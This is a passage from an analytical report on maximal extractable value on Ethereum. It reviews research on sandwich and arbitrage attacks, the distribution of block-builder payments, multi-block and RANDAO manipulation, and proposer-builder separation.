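A miner could in principle also profit from blocks that were already on the ledger. When Ethereum used mining, the network followed whichever version of the ledger had taken the most computing work to produce. Someone with more than half of the network's computing power could therefore build a rival version from an old block and overtake the original. Daian and colleagues pointed out that profits from the trades in the discarded blocks could pay for the computing power, and called such a rewrite a time-bandit attack.

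In one example, a token on an automated market maker rises from $1 to $3 within a day, and the exchange handles $1 million of trades. The attacker rewrites that day's blocks and takes the buyer's side of every trade at the old price, ending up with a million tokens worth $3 each, a gain of $2 million. In March 2019, renting a majority of Ethereum's computing power for 24 hours cost about $1.78 million, according to a website that tracked such costs, so the attack would have made a profit of about $220,000.

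That margin is thin, since the attacker would have only broken even if the token had risen to $2.78. In the example, the attacker also buys a million tokens at $1 and sells them all at $3, although large trades on an automated market maker move the price. And if one miner could profit from rewriting the day, others could try it too, pushing up the cost. Daian and colleagues left that competition to future research. They also note that on-chain exchanges handled $1.5 billion of trades in their busiest month, against an estimated $56 million to control the network for a month. But the $1.5 billion is the total value traded, and an attacker would have needed to capture almost 4% of it to cover the cost.

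A smaller version, the undercutting attack, replaces only a recent block. The attacker takes part of the block's value and leaves some fees unclaimed, so that other miners have a reason to build on the replacement. The most tempting block that Daian and colleagues found contained an arbitrage worth 101.6 ETH, while the miner's ordinary reward was 3 ETH. An error in an exchange's pricing formula had made the arbitrage possible.

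Qin and colleagues later counted the blocks that could have tempted a miner to rewrite the ledger. In the model, a miner with a tenth of the computing power would be tempted once a block's extractable value exceeded four times the block reward and fees. At least 2,407 blocks, or about one in 2,560, passed that threshold between December 2018 and August 2021. The largest opportunity would have been enough to tempt a miner with only 0.1% of the power. These are opportunities calculated from modelled incentives, not observed attacks. Ethereum has since replaced miners with validators, so rented computing power can no longer be used to rewrite its ledger.

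### Half a billion dollars, or 18 million

In an early attempt to count front-running across Ethereum's history, Torres and colleagues found 199,724 cases between July 2015 and November 2020, as reported in *A Flash(bot) in the Pan* (Weintraub, Torres and colleagues, 2022). The total profit was $18.4 million, or about $92 per case. An attack counted as a sandwich only if the attacker bought the same token as the victim, offered a higher gas price than the victim for that purchase, and afterwards sold almost exactly the amount it had bought.

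Qin and colleagues arrived at a far higher total of $540.54 million from sandwich attacks, arbitrage and liquidations between December 2018 and August 2021. They counted a sandwich when all three transactions fell in the same block in the right order, the attacker's two trades came from one address or went through one program, and the amount the attacker sold was within 10% of the amount it had bought. They identified arbitrage as a chain of trades within one transaction that began and ended with the same asset. Lending programs record liquidations explicitly, so the researchers did not have to infer them.

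Weintraub and colleagues applied similar rules to the period from May 2020 to March 2022. *Remeasuring the Arbitrage and Sandwich Attacks of Maximal Extractable Value in Ethereum* (Chi, He and colleagues, 2024) extended the record to August 2023 and loosened the rules. It counted sandwiches with several victims or more than two attacking transactions, and checked whether the attacker made a net profit across all the tokens traded.

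| Study | Period | What it counted | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daian and colleagues | to early 2019 | simple arbitrage | 138,948 | over $6 million (revenue) |
| Torres and colleagues | July 2015 to November 2020 | front-running | 199,724 | $18.4 million |
| Qin and colleagues | December 2018 to August 2021 | sandwiches | 750,529 | $174.34 million |
| | | arbitrage | 1,151,448 | $277.02 million |
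| | | liquidations | 31,057 | $89.18 million |
| Weintraub and colleagues | May 2020 to March 2022 | sandwiches | 1,020,044 | – |
| | | arbitrage | 3,462,678 | – |
| | | liquidations | 32,819 | – |
| Chi and colleagues | to August 2023 | sandwiches | 3,016,971 | – |
| | | arbitrage | 6,331,851 | – |

Differences between the detection rules explain only a small part of the gaps, and the periods studied matter much more. Over the same blocks, Chi and colleagues found 16% more arbitrages than Weintraub's method did, mostly because they recognised trades on more exchanges. Their sandwich count was only 1.2% above that of ZeroMEV, a public dataset. As for the periods, Torres and colleagues' data end in November 2020, just before the busiest months in Qin's. Attacks sent privately to miners account for $81.04 million of Qin's sandwich profits, and Flashbots, the service that made private submission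 routine, produced its first block only in February 2021.

The totals also depend on whether a study counts revenue or profit, and on which addresses it treats as a single trader. Chi and colleagues left out about 92,000 apparently profitable arbitrages because the money went to a different address from the one that made the trade, though in many cases both addresses may well have had the same owner. Studies can also overcount, because three unrelated trades can land in a block in the order of a sandwich by chance.

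Another figure in circulation is $675 million extracted before September 2022. Chi and colleagues mention it as background without giving a source, and they did not measure it. It is hard to reconcile with Qin's total, which had already reached $540 million 13 months before that date, when extraction was still high. The two figures probably cover different sets of exchanges or activities.

### Copying without understanding

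Unlike the bots in the fee wars, which had to find their own trades, copying bots resend a stranger's profitable transaction with their own address in it. Qin and colleagues wrote a program to do this and ran it over 883 million past transactions. It could have profited from 188,365 of them, or about one in 4,700, for a total of 57,037 ETH ($35.37 million). The program took an average of 0.18 seconds to build and test a copy, and 83% of the copies needed no starting capital in ETH beyond the fee.

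The $35.37 million is an estimate of what a copying bot could have earned, not observed profit. Nearly three quarters of the ETH came from three transactions in which somebody seems to have exploited a flaw in another program. The calculation also assumes that there are no other copiers and that the bot always wins by outbidding the original sender by the smallest possible amount. When Qin and colleagues ran the program live for a week, without sending any transactions, it found 166 to copy. The ledger later showed 576 that it could have copied if its node had seen them in time.

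Very few of the copyable transactions were ordinary arbitrage or liquidations. Only 1,268 of more than a million arbitrages were vulnerable to this simple attack, probably because professional searchers had learned to protect themselves. A searcher can write a program that runs only for its owner, or store the address that receives the profit where a copier cannot change it. A better copier could still work out what the trade does and build its own version, but would need much the same knowledge as the original searcher.

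### Sealed bids

Flashbots replaced much of the public bidding with a private auction. Searchers submitted bundles of transactions with sealed bids, miners included the most profitable bundles, and losing bidders paid nothing. Within about a year, miners with an estimated 99.9% of Ethereum's computing power had joined.

Weintraub and colleagues compared average profits per sandwich attack with and without Flashbots. Miners made 0.125 ETH with Flashbots and 0.048 ETH without it, while searchers made 0.02 ETH with it and 0.13 ETH without it. Based on these averages, miners took about 86% of the combined profit with Flashbots and 27% without it. The comparison is rough because the sandwiches outside Flashbots were different attacks, and many took place earlier, when fewer searchers may have been competing. But auction theory predicts a shift in the same direction.

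A searcher in a sealed auction has to guess whether anyone else is interested, whereas in an open auction it can wait and see. Qin and colleagues use a standard model in which n searchers each value the opportunity differently, with every value between zero and some maximum equally likely. In equilibrium, each searcher bids (n − 1)/n of its own value, which is half with two searchers and 90% with ten. Daian and colleagues show that bids approach the full profit when everyone can calculate the same profit from the same public data. In 2019, they also predicted that sealed bids would become the norm once Ethereum gave up mining, because searchers would know in advance who was going to produce the next block and roughly when.

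Data from after that change support the prediction. Chi and colleagues found that the median profit margin on private extraction fell from 6.7% of revenue under Flashbots' original system to 1.9% after September 2022. The median margin in the public mempool was 66.6%, but that figure covers only successful attempts. For the median contract among the most active arbitrage bots, fewer than 40% of public attempts succeeded, and every failure cost a fee.

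To see whether private trades would also have been worth attempting in public, Chi and colleagues calculated an expected profit:

expected profit = profit × success rate − cost of a failure × (1 − success rate).

For instance, a trade that earns 0.02 ETH, succeeds 40% of the time and costs 0.015 ETH when it fails has an expected profit of 0.008 − 0.009 = −0.001 ETH. By this measure, 67.7% of the private front-running arbitrages would have lost money in the mempool. That share may be too high, because the formula appears to use the profit left after the searcher's large private payment, and a searcher bidding in public might have kept more. Still, small opportunities were worth pursuing because failed attempts cost nothing, so the private auction probably increased extraction as well as changing who kept the profit.

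Miners could also have copied the bundles they received and cut out the searchers. Weintraub and colleagues thought this unlikely, because a miner would gain only the small amount that searchers kept and would risk expulsion from Flashbots. In the bond inequality, the gain G was small and the future income L was large. This holds for an average bundle but not necessarily for an exceptional one. In April 2023, a validator found a way to take far more from sandwich bots at once.

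### Better bots or busier markets

If extraction rises with skill, past figures will understate what a more capable intermediary could take. Extraction grew while bots became faster to react, used less gas per trade and carried out more elaborate attacks. Chi and colleagues found that sandwiches with several linked attacking transactions earned almost five times the median profit of ordinary ones, though they made up about 1% of all sandwiches.

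Early revenue from simple arbitrage fell even as bots became quicker and more efficient. In the active months after late 2017, bots often took 10 to 100 ETH a day, but later they took 1 to 10 ETH. Daian and colleagues attribute the decline in the size of opportunities to smaller trades and better exchange designs. Skill determined which bot won, and bots that stopped improving dropped out, but greater skill could not replace the lost price gaps.

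The amount extracted through any one strategy equals the volume of trading, times the value exposed per dollar traded, times the share of that value somebody takes. A more skilled bot mainly raises that share. On the first version of Uniswap in 2019, sandwich attackers took 63.3% of what was available by Qin and colleagues' benchmark, so perfect execution would have raised their profits by only 58%. Qin's sandwich total is more than nine times Torres's figure for all front-running. The studies differ in coverage, so this ratio is not a growth rate, but better execution of the same attack could hardly account for a gap that large.

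Growth in trading is the more likely cause of the rise in extraction. Qin and colleagues observe that extraction rose with the amount of money held in on-chain financial programs, although they did not separate this from other influences. Chi and colleagues link the rapid increase between May and October 2020 to the boom in on-chain finance. Liquidations jumped in March 2020 and May 2021 because the price of ETH collapsed, not because searchers became more skilled.

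A searcher who invents a new attack adds to the value available, so skill can still matter in ways the 63.3% does not capture. A proper test would track profit per dollar traded on the same exchanges over several years and treat new strategies separately. Without such a test, the rise in total extraction is weak evidence that better bots take a larger share.

### Who can see a hidden order

Searchers who watch the mempool can't sandwich an order that a user sends privately. But attackers also use private channels, which makes the statistics easy to misread. Weintraub and colleagues found that between November 2021 and March 2022, attackers sent only 5.6% of sandwiches through the mempool, compared with 81% through Flashbots and 13% through other private routes. Chi and colleagues found that the mempool's share of arbitrage and sandwiches combined fell from 37.1% before September 2022 to 4.7%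 afterwards.

These percentages describe how the attackers sent their own trades. They do not show that most users had hidden their orders, or that hidden orders were safe. Weintraub and colleagues looked for victims of private sandwiches only among publicly visible orders, so their method would have missed any case in which a miner sandwiched an order that a user had sent it privately.

Hiding an order can eliminate the profit from sandwiching it, but not from back-running it. If the recipient of a private order doesn't sandwich it, the user gets a better price and nobody makes the sandwich profit. A large trade still opens a price gap between exchanges, even if nobody saw the trade in advance. Hiding the order only gives the recipient the first chance to profit from that gap.

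Some recipients seem to have used that chance. Among 54,273 private back-running arbitrages between September 2022 and August 2023, Chi and colleagues identified three pairs of builders and searchers that appeared to be working together. In each pair, the searcher accounted for most of the extraction in the builder's blocks and sent most of its trades through that builder. The three searchers took in 206.5 ETH in total, which Chi and colleagues value at nearly $620,000. Their median margins ranged from 44.7% to 80.6%, far above the 1.9% typical of private extraction, as one would expect if nobody was bidding against them. The sum is small and the pattern does not prove collusion, but the pattern shows how hiding an order from the public can make it more profitable for the party that receives it.

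Miners had the same opportunity before builders took over the work. Weintraub and colleagues found two accounts that made 151 private sandwiches between them, with each account using only one miner. The accounts probably belonged to miners who were attacking users themselves. Their sandwiches were about 1% of the 13,238 private sandwiches outside Flashbots, so few miners seem to have done this when they could let searchers do the work and still collect most of the profit.

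Rebate auctions are meant to return some of the back-running profit to the user. MEV-Share and MEV Blocker, which both appeared after September 2022, let searchers compete to trade right after a user's order and pay the user part of the proceeds. Through MEV-Share, the median user received 23.9% of the revenue, while searchers kept 44.2% and builders and validators received 30.6%. Through MEV Blocker, the median user received 37.1%, searchers kept 19.8%, and builders and validators received 42.5%. The rebate resembles the price improvement that a stock wholesaler gives a retail customer. In both cases, the customer receives part of what the order is worth to someone else, and an intermediary's rules set the share.

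MEV-Share and MEV Blocker were both new when Chi and colleagues' data ended in August 2023. Of the 4,122 ETH in back-running revenue that they traced to the public contracts these users traded through, only 442 ETH, or 10.7%, came through the two services.

Random ordering would, at least in theory, take the privilege away from everyone. Weintraub and colleagues argue that it would not stop sandwich attacks, mainly because an attacker can send many copies of its trades, and if the prize is large enough, one success will pay for all the failures. They put the chance that a single attempt succeeds at one in four. It is actually one in six, because three transactions can fall in six equally likely orders and only one is the sandwich the attacker wants, but their main objection still holds.

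## How unevenly the value arrives: payments for Ethereum blocks

Private channels make individual attacks on Ethereum harder to trace, but the winning builders' payments to proposers in the MEV-Boost auction are public. These millions of payments form a price series for a privileged position, with a new price about every 12 seconds.

### What the price includes

A builder earns the priority fees that users attach to their transactions plus direct transfers, and refunds part of this to users of rebate auctions. Öz, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Who Wins Ethereum Block Building Auctions and Why?*, call the result the block's true value. It splits three ways:

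true value = payment to the proposer + builder's profit + any share taken by the relay.

Suppose a searcher finds an arbitrage worth 1 ETH and gives the builder 0.90 ETH, while ordinary fees add 0.02 ETH. The builder receives 0.92 ETH, which is the block's true value. If the builder then pays the proposer 0.90 ETH, that payment leaves out the 0.10 ETH the searcher kept and the 0.02 ETH the builder kept. It also includes some money from users who only wanted their transactions in the block, whatever the order. In 1.19 million blocks from October 2023 to March 2024, known extraction strategies and trading bots run through the Telegram messaging app supplied about 51% of the true value, although they used a tenth of the gas.

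Competition makes the payment a usable proxy for the block's value. Builders can see rival bids during the auction, so the winner only has to beat the runner-up by a tiny amount. In *Does multi-block MEV exist?*, Stichler (2025) points out that the payment therefore estimates the block's value to the second-highest bidder. He cites earlier findings that more than 88% of the auctions were competitive and that the three largest builders each kept an average of 1% to 5.4% of a block's value.

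Those averages are a less reliable guide to the most valuable blocks. In Öz and colleagues' data, Titan, one of the three, had an average margin of 1% per block, but its total profit of 6,084 ETH was about 22% of everything it kept or paid to proposers. The largest builder, beaverbuild, had an average margin of 5.4% but kept about 13% of its total. Both must have kept a larger share of valuable blocks than of ordinary ones, so the payments probably understate value most for the most valuable blocks.

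Other errors can make the figures too high or too low. Three of the ten largest builders won more than 75% of their blocks by paying more than they took in, usually to gain market share. Deals made off the blockchain do not appear in the figures. Some relays calculate the payment from the change in the proposer's balance, so they also count any part of its own deposit that the proposer withdraws in the same block. Data Always, an Ethereum researcher, wrote in February 2024 that this often distorted auctions but cost proposers little, with a median loss of $7 and a total of $4,300 over a month. It could still mislead anyone studying the largest payments, because a full withdrawal of 32 ETH would look like an exceptionally valuable block.

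The series also omits blocks that proposers build themselves. In June 2026 these were about 6.7% of all blocks, and about 80% of them came from MEV-Boost users who had fallen back on their own block, according to ethPandaOps' *When Self-Built Blocks Arrive* (2026). From November 2023 to early June 2024, the median reward was 0.0076 ETH for a self-built block and 0.0380 ETH for one bought through MEV-Boost, according to *Is it worth using MEV-Boost?*, a post on an Ethereum research forum.

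### Ordinary blocks and valuable ones

Wahrstätter, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Time to Bribe*, collected every MEV-Boost payment from the system's launch in September 2022 to 1 May 2023. The 1,312,852 payments totaled about 160,000 ETH, an average of 0.12 ETH. The largest 20% made up 72% of the value, and the largest 10% made up 61%. Payments in the top 10% therefore averaged about 0.74 ETH, compared with 0.043 ETH for those in the bottom 80%. Only 1% of all payments exceeded 1.36 ETH.

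*Time Moves Faster When There is Nothing You Anticipate* reports a median payment of 0.053 ETH over roughly the same period, less than half the mean. A proposer also received a fairly steady reward from the protocol, about 0.034 ETH per block at the time. In an ordinary slot, the proposer earned a little more from the auction than from the protocol reward, and occasionally many times more.

The newest percentiles come from a weaker source, a pseudonymous analyst's blog post titled *The Brutal Hierarchy of Ethereum MEV* (ReldoTheScribe, 2026). It covers 47,073 blocks from 26 January to 1 February 2026. That count is plausible because it is 93% of the week's slots, and validators build about 7% of blocks themselves. Half of the payments were below 0.011 ETH, and 90% were below 0.043 ETH. One in a thousand exceeded 5.72 ETH, and the largest was 69.06 ETH, more than 6,000 times the median.

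| Source | Period | Median (ETH) | Mean (ETH) | 99th percentile (ETH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wahrstätter and colleagues | September 2022 to 1 May 2023 | – | 0.12 | 1.36 |
| *Time Moves Faster When There is Nothing You Anticipate* | September 2022 to mid-2023 | 0.053 | – | – |
| Öz and colleagues, ten largest builders | October 2023 to March 2024 | – | 0.11 | – |
| *Is it worth using MEV-Boost?* | November 2023 to June 2024 | 0.038 | – | – |
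| ReldoTheScribe | 26 January to 1 February 2026 | 0.011 | 0.058 | 0.52 |

Payments seem to have fallen since 2023. In *Transaction Priority & Block Building on Ethereum*, a newsletter from the data firm Coin Metrics, Duschang also describes a decline in the daily total, which he attributes to network improvements, such as private submission, and to competition from other networks. The median fell faster than the mean in these figures, but the last row covers a single week with one extraordinary day, which is not enough to show that payments have become more unequal.

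### Skewed, or heavy-tailed

A distribution is skewed if a minority of large values pulls the mean above the median. It has a heavy tail, which is a stronger property, if very large values are rare but still frequent enough to make up much of the total. The difference matters when estimating how large the next record could be.

An exponential distribution is a convenient benchmark because it is skewed but has a light tail. If payments followed such a distribution with a mean of 0.12 ETH, about one in 70,000 would exceed 1.36 ETH. In the data that Wahrstätter and colleagues collected, one in 100 did, so that kind of skew can't explain the payments.

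Wahrstätter and colleagues presented the inequality as a Lorenz curve, which ranks payments from smallest to largest and shows the share of total value held by the smallest 10%, the smallest 20%, and so on. If all payments were equal, it would be a straight diagonal. The curve measures concentration, but any one point on it gives little information about extremes. If 80% of blocks paid 0.043 ETH and the rest paid 0.44 ETH, the top 20% would still hold 72% of the value, even though no block paid more than 0.44 ETH.

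Even two points on the curve do little to constrain the extremes. The next table compares the observed figures with two standard distributions that have the same mean. In a power law, the chance that a payment exceeds x is proportional to 1/x^a, where a is a constant called the tail index. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the payment follows a bell curve.

| | Observed | Power law (a = 1.26) | Lognormal (σ = 1.5) |
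|---|---|---|---|
| Share of value in the top 20% | 72% | 72% | 74% |
| Share of value in the top 10% | 61% | 62% | 59% |
| Payment that 1 block in 100 exceeds | 1.36 ETH | 0.97 ETH | 1.30 ETH |
| Payment that 1 block in 1,000,000 exceeds | – | about 1,450 ETH | about 50 ETH |

Both come close to the observed shares, but they differ by a factor of nearly 30 on a one-in-a-million block, which occurs about every five months.

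The largest payments on record fit the lognormal badly. *Slow and Steady* (2026) reviewed MEV-Boost data from September 2022 to October 2023 and found a median payment of $84.96, with 90% of blocks below $345.34 and a maximum of $3,149,321, about 37,000 times the median. Its count of more than three million blocks slightly exceeds the number of slots in the period, so the data probably contain some duplicates. Among three million payments, the lognormal in the table would typically produce a maximum about 1,700 times the median, and the power law about 80,000 times. A single maximum is weak evidence, but it favours a tail much closer to the power law.

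Another way to look at the tail is to plot the share of payments above each amount, with both scales logarithmic. On this log-log plot, a power law appears as a straight line with slope −a, while an exponential or lognormal bends downwards. The percentiles from January 2026 give a rough version. Between the 90th and 99th percentiles, the share of payments above the amount falls tenfold while the amount grows 12-fold, which gives a slope of about −0.9. The slope is almost the same from there to the 99.9th percentile, then steepens to about −1.5 between that point and the week's maximum.

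That bend rests on a single block, so it could be chance, or it could be a sign that something limits the largest payments. Some limit must exist, because the amount of ETH is finite. A power law that continued forever would have an infinite mean if its tail index were 1 or less. With an index between 1 and 2, the mean is finite but the variance isn't, so a sample average settles very slowly and tends to jump when a very large payment is added. *Measuring Validator Economics Under Preconfirmations*, which compared groups of validators in August 2025, had a related problem. Its larger datasets tended to have higher averages because they had more chances to include a rare, very big block.

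Reading a slope off a plot is a crude way to estimate the index. *Scaling laws of Stablecoin Transactions* (2026), a study of transfers of dollar-linked tokens, notes that maximum likelihood is generally more reliable than fitting a line. One chooses a cutoff x_min, takes the n values above it and calculates

α = 1 + n ÷ Σ ln(x_i ÷ x_min).

This α describes how quickly the density of payments falls and is one more than the index a used above. The estimate depends on the cutoff, and the formula returns a number whether or not the data follow a power law, so the fit needs a separate test. *Bitcoin UTXO Values Are Heavy-Tailed but not Power-Law Distributed* (2026), for example, found that a power law with an exponential cutoff was often the best fit for the amounts held in Bitcoin's unspent outputs. Such a curve looks heavy-tailed over nearly the whole observed range and then drops steeply.

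None of these studies of block payments has run that kind of test. Wahrstätter and colleagues published the Lorenz curve and the cumulative distribution. ReldoTheScribe calls the distribution a power law without fitting one. Park, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Blockchain Untraceability with Plausible Deniability*, found power-law characteristics in the losses from individual extractions on Ethereum and another network, but this may not apply to block payments, which combine many transactions and pass through an auction. The raw data for a test are available in *mevboost data*, a public collection of winning bids going back to October 2023. Until someone fits the rival curves to them, the evidence supports calling the payments "heavy-tailed over the observed range" but does not support a precise tail index.

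### Three bursts

Large payments cluster, usually when prices move sharply. When the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, MEV payments rose 400% above their usual level for several days, according to Wahrstätter and colleagues.

The second burst came in March 2023. Circle, the company behind USDC, disclosed that $3.3 billion of its reserves were at Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed. Holders rushed to sell, and USDC lost its peg to the dollar until traditional markets reopened after the weekend. Another dollar token, DAI, dropped to about $0.90. Tokens that normally trade at a dollar now had different prices on different exchanges, which created many opportunities for arbitrage. MEV payments rose by 1,000%, whereas ordinary transaction fees usually vary only by a factor of two to four.

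On 31 January 2026, proposers received 1,520 ETH, more than half of that week's 2,751 ETH. ReldoTheScribe puts this at 14 times the normal level, but by the post's totals it was about seven times the average of the other six days. That day nearly doubled the week's mean payment, from about 0.03 to 0.058 ETH. *Ethereum Mega MEV Events* (2026), a companion post, lists four blocks from that evening that paid between 53 and 67 ETH each. Their slot numbers place all four within 93 minutes, and two of them a minute apart. The 69.06 ETH block followed the next afternoon. It contained 13 transactions and paid its proposer about $182,000. The post suggests liquidations or arbitrage as the cause but does not trace the transactions. Duschang's newsletter offers some support for a day of this size, reporting that two builders each had at least one day above 500 ETH in 2026.

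### What a proposer could have forecast

The level of payments is easier to forecast than a particular payment. Öz and colleagues cite research showing that arbitrage between on-chain and centralised exchanges increases with price volatility, and volatile periods in financial markets tend to last. Someone watching prices on the evening of 31 January 2026 could reasonably have expected valuable blocks. If the five largest blocks of those two days had landed in random slots, the chance of four falling within 93 minutes would have been less than one in a thousand.

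Stichler measured how well one payment predicts the next, using roughly 4.3 million slots from September 2022 to May 2024. The correlation was positive but weak, and it dropped sharply over the first two or three slots. He concluded that past payments can moderately predict the value of a block one to three slots ahead, which is 36 seconds at most. The correlation was noticeably stronger between the payments' ranks than between their amounts. A proposer can therefore guess whether the next block will be better or worse than usual more easily than whether it will be extremely valuable.

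Ethereum picks its proposers at least one epoch, or 6.4 minutes, before their slots. By then a proposer may know that the market is turbulent, but recent payments are almost no help in predicting the value of its own block. The proposer learns that value only as the bids come in.

Blocks depend on one another partly because opportunities that nobody takes remain available. *How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers* describes periods when the auction was down and proposers built their own blocks. Prices in on-chain pools drifted away from market prices, and unclaimed value built up for whoever could collect it.

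### Several blocks in a row

Controlling consecutive blocks could be worth more than controlling the same number of separate blocks. For example, some lending programs value collateral at its average price over several blocks. A party that controls all of those blocks can push the price down and hold it there by excluding the trades that would correct it. It can then liquidate loans that were sound at the true price. Researchers call the profit from such strategies multi-block MEV.

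If builders used them regularly, they should win more long runs of blocks than chance would predict. Stichler tested this with 100 simulations that assigned each slot to a builder at random, weighted by that day's market shares. The real data contained fewer runs than the simulations, and the longest was 25 blocks. The result depends on using daily shares. With monthly or overall shares, the real data contained more long runs than chance would predict. Stichler attributes this to shifts in market share, since a builder wins more long runs during the weeks when it dominates than its average share would predict.

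Builders paid more during runs of consecutive blocks, with the average payment per block rising from about 0.05 ETH for single blocks to about 0.08 ETH in runs of nine. These averages are well below the 0.11 to 0.12 ETH in other data from the period, perhaps because the studies treat the largest payments differently, so the trend is more useful than the amounts. Volatile markets could produce the same trend, since they raise payments and also favour particular builders. Within a run, builders paid only slightly more for later blocks than for earlier ones, even though a builder that had spent money in one block to set up a profit in the next should have been willing to pay a great deal for that next block.

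The auction discourages strategies that span several blocks. A builder that moves a price in one block may lose the auction for the next one, and a rival can then collect the profit. Stichler found no sign of deliberate multi-block strategies, but he warns that this protection could disappear if Ethereum began selling the right to build blocks further in advance.

### Waiting for the right block

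A proposer normally receives the payment by following the rules, but one that has promised the slot to somebody else has a reason to cheat when the block is valuable. Suppose a company that runs many validators sells its slots in advance for 0.12 ETH each, the average payment in Wahrstätter and colleagues' data. If it then auctions a slot it has already sold, it keeps the 0.12 ETH but forfeits 1.36 ETH.

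Breaking promises at random would cost the company about 1.24 ETH each time. But it can look at the bids first and break its promise only in the one block out of 100 that pays more than 1.36 ETH. Under the two distributions compared above, that block accounts for between 20% and 39% of the value of all 100, while the forfeit equals about 11% of that total. The company would honour 99% of its promises and still increase its income by roughly a tenth to a little over a quarter, with the larger increase under the thicker-tailed distribution.

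An operator's ability to wait for a rare, valuable block depends on how many validators it runs. With a million validators on the network, a single validator proposes about 2.6 blocks a year and would wait almost 400 years, on average, for a one-in-a-thousand block. An operator with a tenth of all validators proposes 720 blocks a day and gets about five such blocks a week. Small operators can still get lucky, as when someone running a validator alone proposed the 69 ETH block, but a lone validator can't rely on this.

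### Influencing who gets the slot

Large operators can also try to get more than their share of slots. Ethereum chooses its proposers with a shared random number called RANDAO, and *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) calculates how much a validator could gain by influencing it.

Each published block mixes a new value into the number. The proposer computes that value from its private key, so it can't choose the value and nobody else can predict it. But the proposer can leave the value out by not publishing its block. At the end of an epoch of 32 slots, the number determines a future set of 32 proposers. An attacker who controls the last two slots can therefore choose among four outcomes by publishing both blocks, only the first, only the second, or neither. Control of the last k slots gives 2^k outcomes. The attacker computes them all in advance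 and picks the one where the slots it gets are worth the most, after subtracting what it loses on the blocks it skips.

How much this is worth depends on what blocks pay. Alpturer and colleagues first assumed every block pays the same. In a second version, 40% of a skipped block's reward passes to the next block, much as an untaken arbitrage would. In a third, a run of five or more consecutive blocks earns a large bonus, as it might for someone manipulating a lending program's prices. The table gives the attacker's gain over honest behaviour.

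| Attacker's share of the stake | Equal payments | 40% rolls over | Bonus for runs of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 3.4% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| 30% | 4.8% | 5.1–5.2% | 10.3–10.6% |

The bonus is illustrative, not an estimate from market data. Alpturer and colleagues cite Stichler's work as evidence that multi-block extraction is weak today. For now, the first two columns are more realistic.

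The model uses the expected reward for each pattern of blocks, so the attacker does not react to what a particular block pays. Earlier work on Bitcoin mining allowed attackers to do so, and Alpturer and colleagues suggest that a validator who adapts in this way may gain more than they calculated. The uneven payments support this suggestion. Skipping a median block in the last week of January 2026 would have cost an attacker 0.011 ETH in auction income plus the fixed reward, while an extra slot in a later epoch would have brought in 0.058 ETH on average. An attacker who checked the bids could skip low-paying blocks and publish high-paying ones.

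Longer epochs would reduce the gain in all the versions Alpturer and colleagues examined. They also tested a penalty for missing any of an epoch's last eight slots. It is heaviest for the final slot, and missing only that slot costs eight times as much as missing only the eighth from the end. The penalty also grows when several misses fall together, so missing the last two slots costs about twice as much as missing only the last. Validators who run a single machine accidentally miss about 1% to 2% of their slots, at scattered times, so they would rarely pay much. For attackers with 5% to 10% of the stake, a large enough penalty makes honest behaviour close to the best strategy, but the penalty required rises with the attacker's share and the profit available from manipulation.

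## Who keeps the value: Ethereum's block builders

Operators with many validators can wait for valuable blocks and influence who gets the slots. Ethereum's developers also worried that a large company could pay programmers to find extractable value in every block it proposed, while someone running one validator at home could not. The company would earn more on each deposit, attract more deposits and keep growing.

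The developers responded by separating building from proposing. A proposer with no trading skill can auction its slot to specialists. If at least two of them can build equally good blocks, their bids push the price close to the block's full value, and the home validator gets as much for a slot as the company does.

In *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation*, Heimbach, Ferreira Torres and colleagues (2023) studied the auction from its start on 15 September 2022 to 31 March 2023. By early November, more than 85% of blocks came through it. A proposer at the 25th percentile of those who sold their blocks generally earned more than one at the 75th percentile of those who built their own. Proposers' average profits were more than ten times the builders', so proposers kept at least 91% of their combined profits. Mancino and Sevim round this to about 90%.

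Separation was also meant to prevent censorship. A proposer who signs a block without seeing its contents can't easily be pressured to leave out particular transactions. Relays and builders can still be pressured, though, and several relays announced that they would follow US sanctions. Heimbach and colleagues found that blocks built outside the auction were twice as likely to include transactions from sanctioned addresses.

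### What the winner does not have to pay

Suppose builders A and B can both fill a block with transactions worth 0.10 ETH in fees and payments. A trading bot also sends its customers' orders to A alone and offers 0.05 ETH to have them included. The block is worth 0.15 ETH to A and 0.10 ETH to B. Since B loses money on any bid above 0.10 ETH, A can win by bidding slightly more than that and keep almost 0.05 ETH.

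UltraSound, one of the largest relays, introduced a service that lowers the winning bid after the fact. According to Öz and colleagues, the lowered bid exceeds the best rival bid on any relay by one wei, the smallest unit of ETH. At first UltraSound returned the whole difference to the builder, but since March 2024 it has kept half.

The proposer would receive the same 0.10 ETH if the bot's orders were worth 5 ETH instead of 0.05. Payments to proposers can therefore fail to reflect the most valuable opportunities at all when only one builder has them. Rosenmayr and Samadi (2026) describe an extreme case in *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part II*. Over two days in March, a mistaken input by someone swapping tokens through the website of Aave, a lending program, left the builder Titan with about $34 million after it paid the proposer. That is more than ten times the largest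 payment to a proposer in the 2022–23 data described earlier.

If the bot had sent its orders to both builders, each could have bid 0.15 ETH, and the proposer would have received all of it. Sending them only to A costs the proposer 0.05 ETH, which A can share with the bot. A refund of 0.03 ETH, for example, leaves A with 0.02 ETH and makes the orders cheaper for the bot to place. The refund resembles payment for order flow in the stock market, except that here a builder pays for the orders.

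The 0.15 ETH includes only what the senders offered to pay, so A could take even more. A builder that can read private orders could also sandwich them, though it would probably lose the bot's business.

### How a lead grows

A sender that gives its orders to one builder has to wait until that builder wins a slot. If the builder wins half of all slots, the average wait is two slots, or 24 seconds. If it wins 5%, the average is 20 slots, or four minutes, which is far too long for a trade that depends on a brief price difference.

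The bot in the example therefore prefers A if A already wins more often. The bot's orders raise the value of A's blocks, so A can outbid B in more slots. That shortens the wait for inclusion and makes A more attractive to the next sender. B could offer larger refunds, but it can't offer quicker inclusion until it wins more blocks, and it needs the orders to win those blocks. Öz and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem.

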